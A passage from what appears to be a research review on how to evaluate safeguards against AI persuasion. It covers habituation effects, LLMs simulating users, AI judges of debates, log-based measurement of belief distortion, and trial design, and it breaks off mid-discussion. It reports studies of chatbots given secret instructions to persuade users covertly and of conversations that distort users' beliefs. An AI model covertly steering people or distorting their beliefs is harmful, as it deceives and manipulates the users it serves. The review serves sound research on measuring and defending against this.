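The immediate effect, here 0.40, is the gain for people who have just got the safeguard. The habituation effect, here −0.25, is the difference between long-term and first-time users. Their sum, 0.15, is the total effect of having had the safeguard all along. A single-session study would measure only the immediate effect. The last row gives what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. People who lose the safeguard do 0.10 worse than people who never had it, so they had come to depend on it.

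Turning the safeguard on and off at random for the same user would be simpler, but the results could mislead, because someone who had it yesterday may behave differently without it today. Staggered starts, though, divide participants among many groups, so each comparison is less precise. Wang and Baiocchi designed their method for algorithms that give a single recommendation and never change, but they think the same concepts apply to language models.

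### Guessing the purpose of the study

A participant who sees a prompt to name an argument's weakest premise can guess that the researchers hope she will be critical. If she plays along, the safeguard looks more effective than it is. In persuasion experiments, a participant might move towards the AI's position to please the researchers or resist because she feels pushed, so the results could overstate or understate the AI's influence.

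Longer studies don't fully solve this problem. Participants in the eight-week experiment also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. One remedy is to measure the outcome in a separate survey that doesn't mention the chatbot.

### Models that change before the results appear

Experiments take months to run and publish, and by then most people have moved on to newer models. Earlier researchers concluded that AI was no more persuasive than ordinary campaign methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Old experiments therefore probably understate how persuasive current models are.

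It is hard to predict whether safeguards will help users more or less as models improve. A newer model makes fewer mistakes, so users need less protection, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Researchers could keep their findings current by publishing the whole procedure so that others can rerun it with each new model.

### Can AI models stand in for users?

A language model playing a user could test a safeguard thousands of times overnight, without the months needed to recruit people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, checked how realistically models play this role. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models, each playing the poster, read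 each reply and decided whether it would change the poster's view.

The models agreed with the real posters only slightly, with a kappa between 0.079 and 0.178. They were wrong about 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Some were persuaded too easily and others too rarely, so how urgent a safeguard looked could depend on which model simulated the user. Using several models wouldn't solve the problem, because they agreed with each other considerably more than with people. People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post.

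Predicting what will change a particular stranger's mind is hard, and another person might not do much better than the models. A simulation could also be useful if it got only the averages right. But someone testing a safeguard needs to know which arguments persuade people, and the models' different preferences suggest that they may predict this poorly.

AI judges also don't reliably predict how people respond when they see both sides of a question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had people and AI models judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for an assigned answer instead, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

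The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The models also started with far less room to improve than the people did. Still, a company that tested a two-sided display on AI judges could have concluded that the display helps or harms, depending on the model it chose.

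Simulation seems more useful for predicting what the AI will do than what people will think. Before their experiment, Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot its secret instructions and participants' earlier conversations to see how often it would bring up basic income. The third of users with the most predicted openings for the topic later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest. Researchers could similarly check before a study whether an AI keeps a planted flaw in its argument.

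### What can real conversations show?

Chat logs record people asking their own questions about matters in which they have a stake. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

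Logs can reveal problems that are too rare for an experiment to find. If 300 people each had one ordinary conversation, there would be about an 80% chance that none of the conversations showed severe potential to distort beliefs. But at 100 million conversations a day, the same rate, about 1 in 1,300, means about 76,000 conversations with that potential.

More than 95% of the classifications were within one level of a human's rating, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the scale had only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

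Logs also rarely show what happened to the user. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgments. They point out that people who regret following the AI may never return to say so. If Nadia asked for a verdict on meat and adopted it without thinking, her conversation might look the same as that of someone who thought the verdict over afterwards.

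Without a control group, the causes of any pattern also remain unclear. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have contributed, but different users may have started giving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more. The same problem would arise if a company compared its logs from before and after introducing a safeguard.

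### Testing a safeguard among real users

Studies could fill this gap by combining real conversations with random assignment. A company could give a safeguard to a random half of its users, let everyone ask whatever they like, and later invite a random sample from both halves to judge new arguments without AI. The Turkish school experiment came fairly close, with a randomly assigned safeguard and real schoolwork. Velez and colleagues randomly assigned persuasion instead of a safeguard against it, but their platform shows that researchers can run such an experiment for months without a company's help.

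One obstacle is that the effects in everyday use are small. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, a study would need about 250 people for an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that halved the effect of the open conversation about basic income. It would need more than 20,000 for the same chance of detecting one that halved the effect of the hidden persuasion. Researchers would have to recruit even more people to allow for dropout, since about 19% of participants in the eight-week experiment did not complete the final survey.

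Researchers also can't keep people without the safeguard away from other AI tools, or stop people with it from switching to a chatbot that lacks it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about control groups that use AI anyway, and recommends recording what each group actually used. Researchers should still compare everyone assigned to the safeguard with everyone who wasn't, including those who switched. Excluding people who switched would make the safeguard look more effective than it is if those who left were the ones who disliked thinking.

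Companies have the users but may have little reason to run the experiment. De Jong points out that safeguards which slow people down are hard to justify in workplaces that reward speed, especially if a competitor offers the same help without the delay. A company may also not want to learn that its users have become worse at judging arguments.

Ethics is less of an obstacle than in a stress test, because users without the safeguard would only get the chatbot they already have. But ordinary conversations contain too few known errors to show whether people notice them. Users could agree in advance to receive an occasional flawed argument, like the fake phishing emails companies send their employees. The chatbot could point out the flaw as soon as they responded. A few of these a month would give researchers known errors to score without making most of the warnings useful. Users who agreed might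 read more carefully than usual, but they would have to keep it up for months.
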